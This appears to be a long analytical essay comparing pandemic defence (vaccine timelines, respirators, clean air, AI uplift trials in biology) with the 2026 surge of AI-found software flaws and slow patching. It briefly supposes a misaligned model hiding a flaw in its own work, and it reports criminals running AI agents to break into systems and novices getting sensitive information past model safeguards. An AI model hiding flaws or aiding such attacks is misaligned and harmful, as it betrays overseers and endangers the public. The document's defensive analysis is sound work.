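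All these estimates are probably too high. CEPI funded the study, though Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. More importantly, they extended the model behind Watson's estimate that vaccines saved 19.8 million lives in their first year, which is probably also too high. The new scenarios allow for governments relaxing restrictions early, but cannot show how people would have behaved had they known in February 2020 that a vaccine was coming in April. They also move the whole rollout forward, not just the authorisation, so factories would have had to be ready by April too.

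With those reservations, dividing the main estimate of 8.33 million deaths by 232 days gives about 36,000 lives saved for every day that vaccination starts earlier, though the true value would vary a lot from month to month. At that average, even the two days gained from instant design would have saved about 72,000 lives, which makes a better design tool well worth having. The 150 days gained from halving the time for the trials and the first batch would have saved about 5.4 million, if factories had kept up.

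### The steps that are slow by choice

An optimist can reply that many of the slow steps are rules and habits that people can change in an emergency, and the pandemic provides good evidence for this. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another. The FDA reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days, while an ordinary review takes most of a year. Moderna reported its first antibody results on 18 May and began phase 3 on 27 July. If it had started phase 3 immediately after those results, it might have saved another 70 days, or a fifth of the total, without any new technology.

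Researchers could also have run challenge trials, in which they vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. A challenge trial takes weeks because nobody has to wait for infections to happen naturally. British researchers began infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in March 2021, three months after Britain had started vaccinating the public. Many people had volunteered much earlier, and the risk to healthy young adults was low. Ethics and caution caused most of the delay, and these are the kind of obstacles the optimist has in mind.

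This argument has limits. Bundibugyo virus has killed 49% of confirmed patients in the DRC, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026), so no ethics committee would let researchers infect volunteers with it. The immune system needs weeks to respond to a vaccine, whatever the rules are. Some rules exist because earlier vaccines harmed people, and rushing a bad vaccine to a whole country could do more damage than a delay.

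AI could help cut a large part of the 259 days that Moderna's trials took. The dosing schedule and the wait for an immune response account for only 42 of them. The rest depended on how quickly people fell ill and how much evidence regulators wanted. AI may help most by giving regulators enough confidence to accept less trial evidence, for example by showing that an antibody level reliably predicts protection across a whole virus family. Regulators would need to check that work before an outbreak, as Amodei proposes for AI methods in general. If they wait until the next pandemic to decide which antibody level to accept, the decision will take up some of the 100 days.

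## Whether a vaccine could arrive before an engineered pathogen spreads

Whether a vaccine in 100 days would be soon enough depends on how fast the disease spreads. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

Growth also depends on the time between one infection and the next. If that time is *g* days, new infections double every *d* = *g* × ln 2 / ln R days, and over a response time of *T* days they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). The table shows this growth over 100 days and over the 342 days that Moderna's vaccine took. It assumes five days between infections, which is roughly right for COVID-19.

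| R | Doubling time | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 342 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 days | Runs short of people | Runs short of people |
| 2 | 5 days | 1 million-fold | Runs short of people |
| 1.5 | 9 days | 3,300-fold | Runs short of people |
| 1.2 | 19 days | 38-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 0.9 | None (shrinking) | Falls by 88% | Falls by over 99.9% |

At an R of 3, one infection would in theory become 3.5 billion in 100 days. The real number would be lower because people who recover are usually immune, which leaves fewer people to infect. New infections start to fall once two thirds of the population is immune, but so many people are infected by then that, in the simplest models, about 94% eventually catch the disease.

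The clock for the 100 Days Mission also starts when somebody recognises the threat, not at the first infection. If 1,000 people have the disease by then, an epidemic with an R of 3 runs short of people to infect about a month sooner, around day 70. At an R of 1.2, about 225,000 people would have caught it by day 100. That would be a disaster, but a vaccine could still protect almost everyone else.

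COVID-19 had an R of about 3 in many countries in early 2020. The vaccines arrived in time to help billions of people because governments closed schools and businesses and people avoided one another, which kept R close to 1 for much of the year. A vaccine can arrive in time against a disease that spreads this fast only if something else slows the disease first. Even then, getting a vaccine sooner matters, because at an R of 1.2 an outbreak is nearly 7,000 times smaller on day 100 than on day 342.

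### A near-worst case

In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) imagined a much harder case for RAND, a new airborne disease that kills everyone it infects. In their scenario, the government does almost everything right. It recognises the danger at the first death, and everyone stays at home except 16 million vital workers, who keep food, power and hospitals going. The 100 Days Mission succeeds, and 30 days later there is enough vaccine for the whole country.

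The vaccine would still be too late. Patel and colleagues used a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate from China's Hubei province just after the Wuhan lockdown. At that rate, infections would grow from one worker to half of the 16 million in about 23 doublings, by day 79. The vaccine would reach people on day 130.

They say they are not confident that such a pathogen is biologically possible, and their doubling time looks too pessimistic for a country under lockdown. Many of the cases doctors report just after a lockdown begins come from earlier infections, and Hubei's lockdown had nearly ended its epidemic by mid-March. Still, even a perfect 100 Days Mission would be 51 days too late in this scenario, and it is hard to see how a vaccine programme could save that much time.

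### Masks, cleaner air, tests and isolation

Patel and colleagues conclude that the workers would need physical protection until the vaccine arrived. They suggest reusable rubber respirators, tight-fitting masks that let through about one particle in 200. Some models also filter exhaled air. If everyone in a room wears one of these, a virus has to pass through two filters to infect somebody, and only about one particle in 40,000 gets through both.

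Cleaner air would provide the rest of the protection. Opening a window dilutes the virus in a room, a filter removes it, and ultraviolet light can inactivate it. Patel and colleagues estimate that respirators would be enough even for workers in very risky jobs if their workplaces also had clean air equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour. That rate removes about 92% of airborne particles each hour.

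Patel and colleagues estimate that protecting the vital workforce within a year would cost about $1.8 billion, for 16 million respirators and 10 million portable filters. Spreading the purchases over three to five years would halve the cost. Even $1.8 billion is only about twice what the US government committed to developing Moderna's vaccine. But the researchers knew of no evidence that the United States has enough of either product.

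These calculations assume that nobody takes off a respirator indoors, even to eat. If half of a population wore perfect respirators and the other half wore none, R would only halve, because the unprotected people would keep infecting one another. For a disease with an R of 3, R would fall to 1.5, and infections would increase 3,300-fold in 100 days.

Isolation works best when people fall ill before they can infect others, which was mostly true of SARS in 2003. Many people with COVID-19 infected others before they had any symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough. Rapid tests can detect infections earlier, but they only reduce spread if people take them often and can afford to stay at home after a positive result.

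### Buterin's estimate

Buterin claims that such defences could cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. He supposes that transmission would fall roughly fourfold with cleaner air, threefold if people learned immediately that they were infected and stayed at home, and 1.5-fold with a general boost to the immune system in the airways, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction.

Buterin thinks this would be enough to stop even measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring R down to 1 or below. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, would leave R between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. But stopping the original COVID-19 virus would take only slightly more than a threefold cut, so the defences would still have stopped that pandemic even if his estimate were several times too high.

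Multiplying the factors is right only if each defence removes the same share of infections whether or not the others are in use, which is probably not the case. Suppose 60% of infections happen in public buildings and 40% at home. Filters prevent 90% of the infections in public buildings and none at home, which cuts the total by a factor of 2.2. Isolation prevents 80% of the infections in public buildings and 20% of those at home, which cuts the total by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the two factors gives a fivefold cut, but the real cut is threefold, because both defences work mainly in public buildings and prevent few of the infections at home.

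The individual factors are uncertain too. Air filters do little for two people talking face to face. If a fifth of infections happen at that distance, filters would have to prevent 94% of the rest to achieve Buterin's fourfold cut. The immune boost is the most speculative of the three factors, though his estimate would still be 12 without it.

A combined three- to sixfold cut in transmission seems a safer guess for equipment that exists today. That would not stop measles in a population without immunity, but it could give a vaccine programme time to work. For example, a fourfold cut would bring an R of 6 down to 1.5. A single case would then lead to thousands of new infections by day 100, whereas without the cut the epidemic would already have reached nearly everyone.

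Somebody also has to install the equipment. Buterin leaves this to a future AI, but for now landlords, employers and schools would have to do it. They would pay for the filters and the electricity, while most of the benefit would go to other people. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* says that American preparedness agencies face needless limits on funding defences other than drugs, and proposes lifting them. Rich countries took decades to clean up their drinking water, which has a similar problem of shared benefits.

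### How a deliberate release could differ from COVID-19

COVID-19 was first noticed in one city, and nobody was trying to defeat the response. An attacker could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop, or release it in several places at once. At the doubling time Patel and colleagues use, every tenfold increase in the number of people infected at the start gives defenders 11 fewer days. If an attacker released two pathogens, scientists would need two vaccines and two sets of trials, and factories would have to make both vaccines.

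A disease could also spread widely before anybody became seriously ill. At an R of 3, a month's delay in detection allows six rounds of infection, which would multiply the number of new infections by about 700 before work on a vaccine began. To shorten the delay, Patel and colleagues recommend constantly searching for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Buterin expects such monitoring to make it very hard for a pandemic to spread unnoticed.

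Some biological attacks would be easier to handle than a pandemic. Anthrax, for instance, does not normally pass from person to person, so cases don't keep doubling while experts work on a response. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and doctors could use existing antibiotics to treat other people who had been exposed.

### Attackers' and defenders' advantages

Moulange says biology favours attackers and lists four advantages for them and one for defenders. He credits the list to a RAND paper, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

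- **Speed.** Pathogens copy themselves and spread, while people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine.
- **Cost.** Making one dangerous sample costs far less than making billions of doses.
- **Choice.** More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans. An attacker needs only one, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- **Failure.** An attacker can keep trying until somebody stops them, while a single failure by the defenders could start a pandemic.
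- **Resources.** Defenders have more money, more laboratories and more experts, and they can work openly. Turner warns that this advantage, the only one on the defenders' side, could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

The list describes a race between a pathogen and a vaccine convincingly, but it is less convincing about defences that are already in place. An air filter works against many airborne pathogens, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose. Defences can also end an outbreak without blocking every infection. If a city's defences hold R at 0.8, each person infected at the start leads to an outbreak of about five people before it dies out.

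Attackers also have fewer useful pathogens to choose from than the total of 1,500 suggests, because most don't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic. The defenders' single advantage may be greater than it appears. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

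Amodei made much the same case in a January 2026 essay. He wrote that pathogens spread by themselves, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, so most of the harm will happen first unless they are extremely quick. He hopes that better technology, including air purification, could shift the balance towards defenders, but until then he expects preventing attacks to be the main defence. This is a good argument against relying on vaccines and for buying filters and respirators early, though he puts less weight on the latter.

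Amodei worries most that AI will give the ability to cause a pandemic to people who want to cause one. At present, someone skilled enough to make a biological weapon probably has a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the training. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction that attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become widely possible, but that within a few years somebody could well carry out a major one, which might kill or injure millions of people.

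### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, one OpenAI model could answer troubleshooting questions better than 94% of virologists in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models. But a model that answers questions well may be unable to teach a beginner to do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete tasks resembling those involved in making a virus, with a harmless one as a stand-in. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

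Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful than they first thought, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial can't show that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The people with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with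 a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Hong's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, so the trial gives some reason to doubt the higher figure for the models of that time.

The experiment was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process from beginning to end. It was harder in others, because they couldn't ask another person for help or practise outside the sessions.

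AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilful users could presumably have got more out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

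Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the two results are only partly explained by novices' lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people pick up at a laboratory bench. They re-examined one task using the Hong trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding was up to 41%, not 21%.

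Many of the others had received bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't run a new trial, and the 29 may have been the more capable participants. But their analysis of the newer models makes the original result a poor guide to what a novice could do with late-2026 AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

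AI may also come to need less human help with laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. If automated laboratories become common, a user's lack of manual skill will matter less, although a laboratory that accepts remote orders can also check who is placing them.

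### What the companies and forecasters think

The companies' own assessments have become more worrying since the Hong trial. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

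Those judgements are about what the model can do without its strictest safeguards. Fable 5.2, the version Anthropic sells to everyone, blocks many biology requests, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions help only while people can't get an equally capable model without safeguards.

Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported such work. A trained scientist already has the practical skills that Hong's volunteers lacked and can more easily spot bad advice, so a trial of novices leaves out some of the people AI could help most.

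RAND's Steph Guerra is somewhat more reassuring. She says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast. She is the lead author of a plan with nine measures to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers, none of which depends on making a vaccine before a pathogen spreads.

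Even a large improvement in novices' abilities might raise the risk by less than people expect, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They had overestimated how much AI would help in the Hong trial, so their numbers deserve some caution, but that increase would still be a very good reason to buy the respirators.

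## What the 2026 surge in AI-found software flaws shows

Nobody has yet had to stop an engineered pathogen, so arguments about stopping one have to rely on models, laboratory trials and past outbreaks. Software defenders faced a real test in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in bulk, and from April the company gave it only to selected defenders. They had to get the flaws fixed through existing institutions, such as software companies, volunteer programmers and the IT departments that install updates. If anything, the conditions favored the defenders, because they had one of the best tools in the world and a head start of several months.

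### How a fix reaches users

Before anyone can write a patch, a second person has to reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is, then report it to the program's maintainers, who are responsible for its code. Once the maintainers release a new version, companies that have built the program into their own products have to update those products too. For example, billions of devices use a free library called wolfSSL to secure their connections, so many manufacturers have to add a wolfSSL fix to their products before the devices' owners can install it.

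Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay gives maintainers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. Researchers eventually publish because otherwise a slow maintainer could ignore the report for years, and users wouldn't know they needed to protect themselves. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers usually publish 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

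### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the Glasswing programme on 7 April 2026. In the first few weeks, the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

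Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", meaning reported privately to maintainers (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports from other people, and somebody has to read each one before rejecting it.

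Anthropic counted patches for 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, but the figure was bound to be low so early in the programme. If maintainers fixed every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing about it, then six weeks in they would have fixed none of the flaws reported since the programme began, even though they would eventually fix them all. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without announcing that it concerns security.

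The same problem makes another of Anthropic's figures look too good. The company said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. After a few weeks, only the quick patches can be timed, so the average leaves out all the flaws that will take months.

Anthropic (2026) has since published newer totals on its dashboard:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
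| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 12% still mixes old reports with new ones. A fairer measure is the share fixed among the 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May, which maintainers had known about for at least 164 days by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports. It could be somewhat higher if many of the early reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company found duplicates and stopped counting them in the autumn.

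So the 6% was an unfair measure, but repair has still been slow. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the reports they already had, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Findings also wait for review before they reach maintainers. Six outside firms check the model's findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of almost 38,000. Anthropic says it has confirmed many more flaws than it has had the capacity to report. If only half of the unreported findings were real, maintainers would still have more than 16,000 reports to come. Finding flaws faster would do little to increase the number of patches, though it might help people fix the worst flaws first.

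The head start was temporary. Counted from Glasswing's launch, UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. By the end of that period, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

### Mozilla and the volunteers

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Those 271 fixes are nearly three times the number of patches Anthropic had counted across all 281 projects by 22 May.

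Mozilla employs engineers who know Firefox well, and it can automatically test fixes and send them to most users' browsers. It also chose to look for these flaws, so it could have staff ready to deal with them. Many small open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers with other jobs, who may receive a dozen unsolicited security reports at once. Firefox is also open source, so public code doesn't explain the difference.

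Companies fixing their own code were also quick. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, people used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic gives much the same explanation for the speed: a company can change its own code, while an outsider has to wait for a volunteer to make the fix.

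AI therefore helps most where an institution already has people to act on the flaws AI finds. Ee and Kraprayoon's proposed Warp Speed for cyber defence would try to supply such people where they are missing. Paying a few hundred maintainers to work full time would cost very little by AI industry standards, and would probably lead to more patches than a better bug-finding model would.

### Doubts about the figures

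Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its model is exceptional. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data was "fishy", and that the company was asking everyone to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

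Anthropic has a good reason to keep most details secret, since a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. To partly make up for this secrecy, it publishes a "hash", a string of characters calculated from the text, for each report it has sent or plans to send. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the text, but the hashes can't show that the thousands of unreleased reports describe real flaws.

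Five months after his complaint, Schneier (2026) quoted in *AI Vulnerability Finding* a social media user's claim that, in the previous month, people had found 3% of all the critical flaws in history. He commented, "It is a new world out there." The 3% is not a careful estimate, and Schneier didn't withdraw his criticism of Anthropic, but he evidently no longer doubted that AI was finding flaws on a huge scale.

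Daniel Stenberg raises a more specific doubt. He maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Mythos produced five findings about curl. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, as of November, that 94% of the findings its outside firms checked were real. If nine in ten findings were real in every project, three or more false alarms out of five would turn up less than 1% of the time. This may be partly because curl is unusually well tested. When a program has few flaws left to find, a larger share of what a model reports will be mistakes. Anthropic's definition of a real finding is also generous, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and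 ones the maintainers don't intend to fix. About 63% of the reports maintainers had received by November had not gone through the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them unchecked.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. When Glasswing was almost five months old, he compared Anthropic's dashboard with the more detailed ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Some of the gap may be due to sloppy record-keeping, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice. That would still be a problem, because the ledger is meant to let outsiders check the company's claims.

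He also found that Claude exaggerates severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Any total of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings is therefore probably much too high. A maintainer with one free evening may also spend it on a report marked "critical" that turns out to be minor.

Despite these doubts, Glasswing has had real results. Mozilla's 271 fixes are in a browser that people use every day, and Garrity himself calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for discovering flaws. But the doubts are a reason to pay more attention to the number of patches than to the number of discoveries.

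### What attackers did with the same months

The best evidence on attackers comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). Researchers and companies publicly disclosed 5,045 software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

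AI probably accounts for much of that doubling, but nobody can say how much because the public records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Glasswing's open-source scans account for very little of it, having led to 230 entries in the main public catalogue by November. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a US government count of more than 67,000 new entries by September.

The figure of one in 431 gives some grounds for optimism. Most flaws are too minor, obscure or awkward for criminals to bother with. But the figure will rise, as Anthropic's early patch count will, because attackers had had only a few weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August.

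Attackers also used more flaws. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives this as a rise from 10.5 a month to 18. The number of flaws used by attackers that Google considers high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Attacks through known flaws rose from between two and three a month to about seven. Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor knows about them, rose from eight a month to 11, though there were 22 in August alone. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into attacks. Attackers are probably using AI most where defenders are slowest, between the release of a patch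 and its installation.

One case shows how short that period can be. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which companies use to manage computers remotely. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and within seven days it saw five more. Although the AI was working for the defenders, customers who hadn't updated in the first week were still in danger. Google says that attacks through AI-found flaws are an early indicator and not yet an established trend. In June, VulnCheck raised a related worry that attackers would discover some of the flaws Anthropic had found before the company reported them.

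*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports a similar case. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, patched two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them, but defenders still had to find out which ones worked.

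Attack times of a few days make coordinated disclosure harder. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. This wait protects users much less if an attacker can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch in the first week.

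From January 2027, Anthropic will also give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes details of a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. It may allow another 14 days if the maintainers are making progress. The argument for shorter deadlines is that secrecy is less useful when other people's models can find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else may well have found them first. But maintainers could not keep up with a 90-day deadline, so with a 30-day one Anthropic will probably publish many flaws that have no patch. Its promise to agree on a manageable pace with each project may matter more than the deadline.

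### Attacks run by AI

In October 2026, a researcher at the security company NorForge came across more than 20 control panels that criminals had left open on the internet. The criminals were using them to direct AI agents that broke into organisations' systems. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that one Chinese-speaking group had over 1,100 attack projects on 14 of the panels, aimed mostly at organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia.

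The researcher told Reuters that the agents attacked more than 1,200 shopping sites and affected more than 100 companies in about 23 hours, and that each successful break-in cost about $50 in AI fees (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*).

If the agents got into about 100 of the 1,200 sites, they succeeded roughly once in every twelve attempts. That rate is profitable at these prices, though it would be poor for a human attacker. Defences that stop eleven attempts out of twelve may have been enough when each attempt took a skilled person several days. The harm was smaller than one might expect from the number of victims, since two of the best-known companies said that the attackers had not reached sensitive data. However, another criminal using the same tool did get credit card details.

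These were also only the attackers careless enough to leave their panels open. Snorre saw no sign of government hackers on those panels and assumed that they know how to protect theirs. The campaign is better evidence of how cheap such attacks have become than of how many there are.

Google has reported faster attacks, including one in which a criminal group used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other login details in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). An attack that short could end before a security team that reads its alerts each morning sees any of them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expected criminals to move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". In November Google described what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end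 with no human involved, mainly against French websites.

Defenders have had successes too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes was written with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented that.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

If attackers can exploit a flaw in four days and a hospital takes months to patch it, faster patching will help some organisations but will never be enough for all of them. Anthropic's advice in May included measures that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second check at login and keeping detailed logs. A more ambitious approach is to write software in which certain kinds of flaw can't occur.

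Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. Roughly seven in ten of the catalogued flaws described publicly on Anthropic's dashboard in early November were of this type. Programmers can prevent most of these errors by using a language such as Rust, which checks how a program handles memory.

Formal verification goes further. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it never will. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. The proof applies to every input within its stated scope, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The method has existed for decades, but it was so laborious that hardly anyone used it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

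In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

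These proofs help with one of the hardest problems for defensive AI, that a misaligned model might hide a flaw in its work. The checking program accepts or rejects a proof on its logic alone, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to be trustworthy. People still have to check that it proves the right property, but a short statement of what a program must never do is much easier to read than a hundred thousand lines of code.

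The proofs cover less than they may seem to. The RISC-V result applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't cover larger inputs. A proof about memory also can't rule out other mistakes. Anthropic's leading example from May was a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. The software didn't check the certificate properly, a flaw that a program with flawless memory handling could also have. The 123 libraries are a small part of the world's software, much of which is old, closed to outsiders, and running in equipment that nobody plans to replace.

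This probably favours defenders in the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to be harder to attack than ever once programmers use such models as they write, but he warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of worms and fuzzers also describes a bad period followed by better software. A water company whose pumps run on code from 2009 could remain vulnerable for a long time.

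### Patches and vaccines

The finding that applies best to biology is that faster discovery moves the bottleneck to delivery. For Moderna's vaccine, the slow steps already came after design. The software surge adds evidence that later steps don't speed up on their own when the first one does, even when the experts are willing and everyone can see the backlog.

Software should be an easier case than vaccines. A patch needs no factory, refrigerators, nurses or clinical trial. Programmers can run thousands of automatic tests on a patch in an afternoon, and if it still breaks something, they can usually go back to the old version, whereas a vaccine can't be taken back once people have received it. This makes the slow progress since April more worrying for biology.

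In other respects, software is harder to protect. One vaccine can protect people against a virus for months or years, while a large program may contain hundreds of separate flaws, each needing its own patch. Governments promised to buy COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, but hardly anyone pays the volunteers who maintain free software, even though governments and companies depend on it.

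Biology has no real equivalent of formal verification, because nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a class of weakness. Clean indoor air probably comes closest, because a filter works even against airborne pathogens that scientists have never seen.

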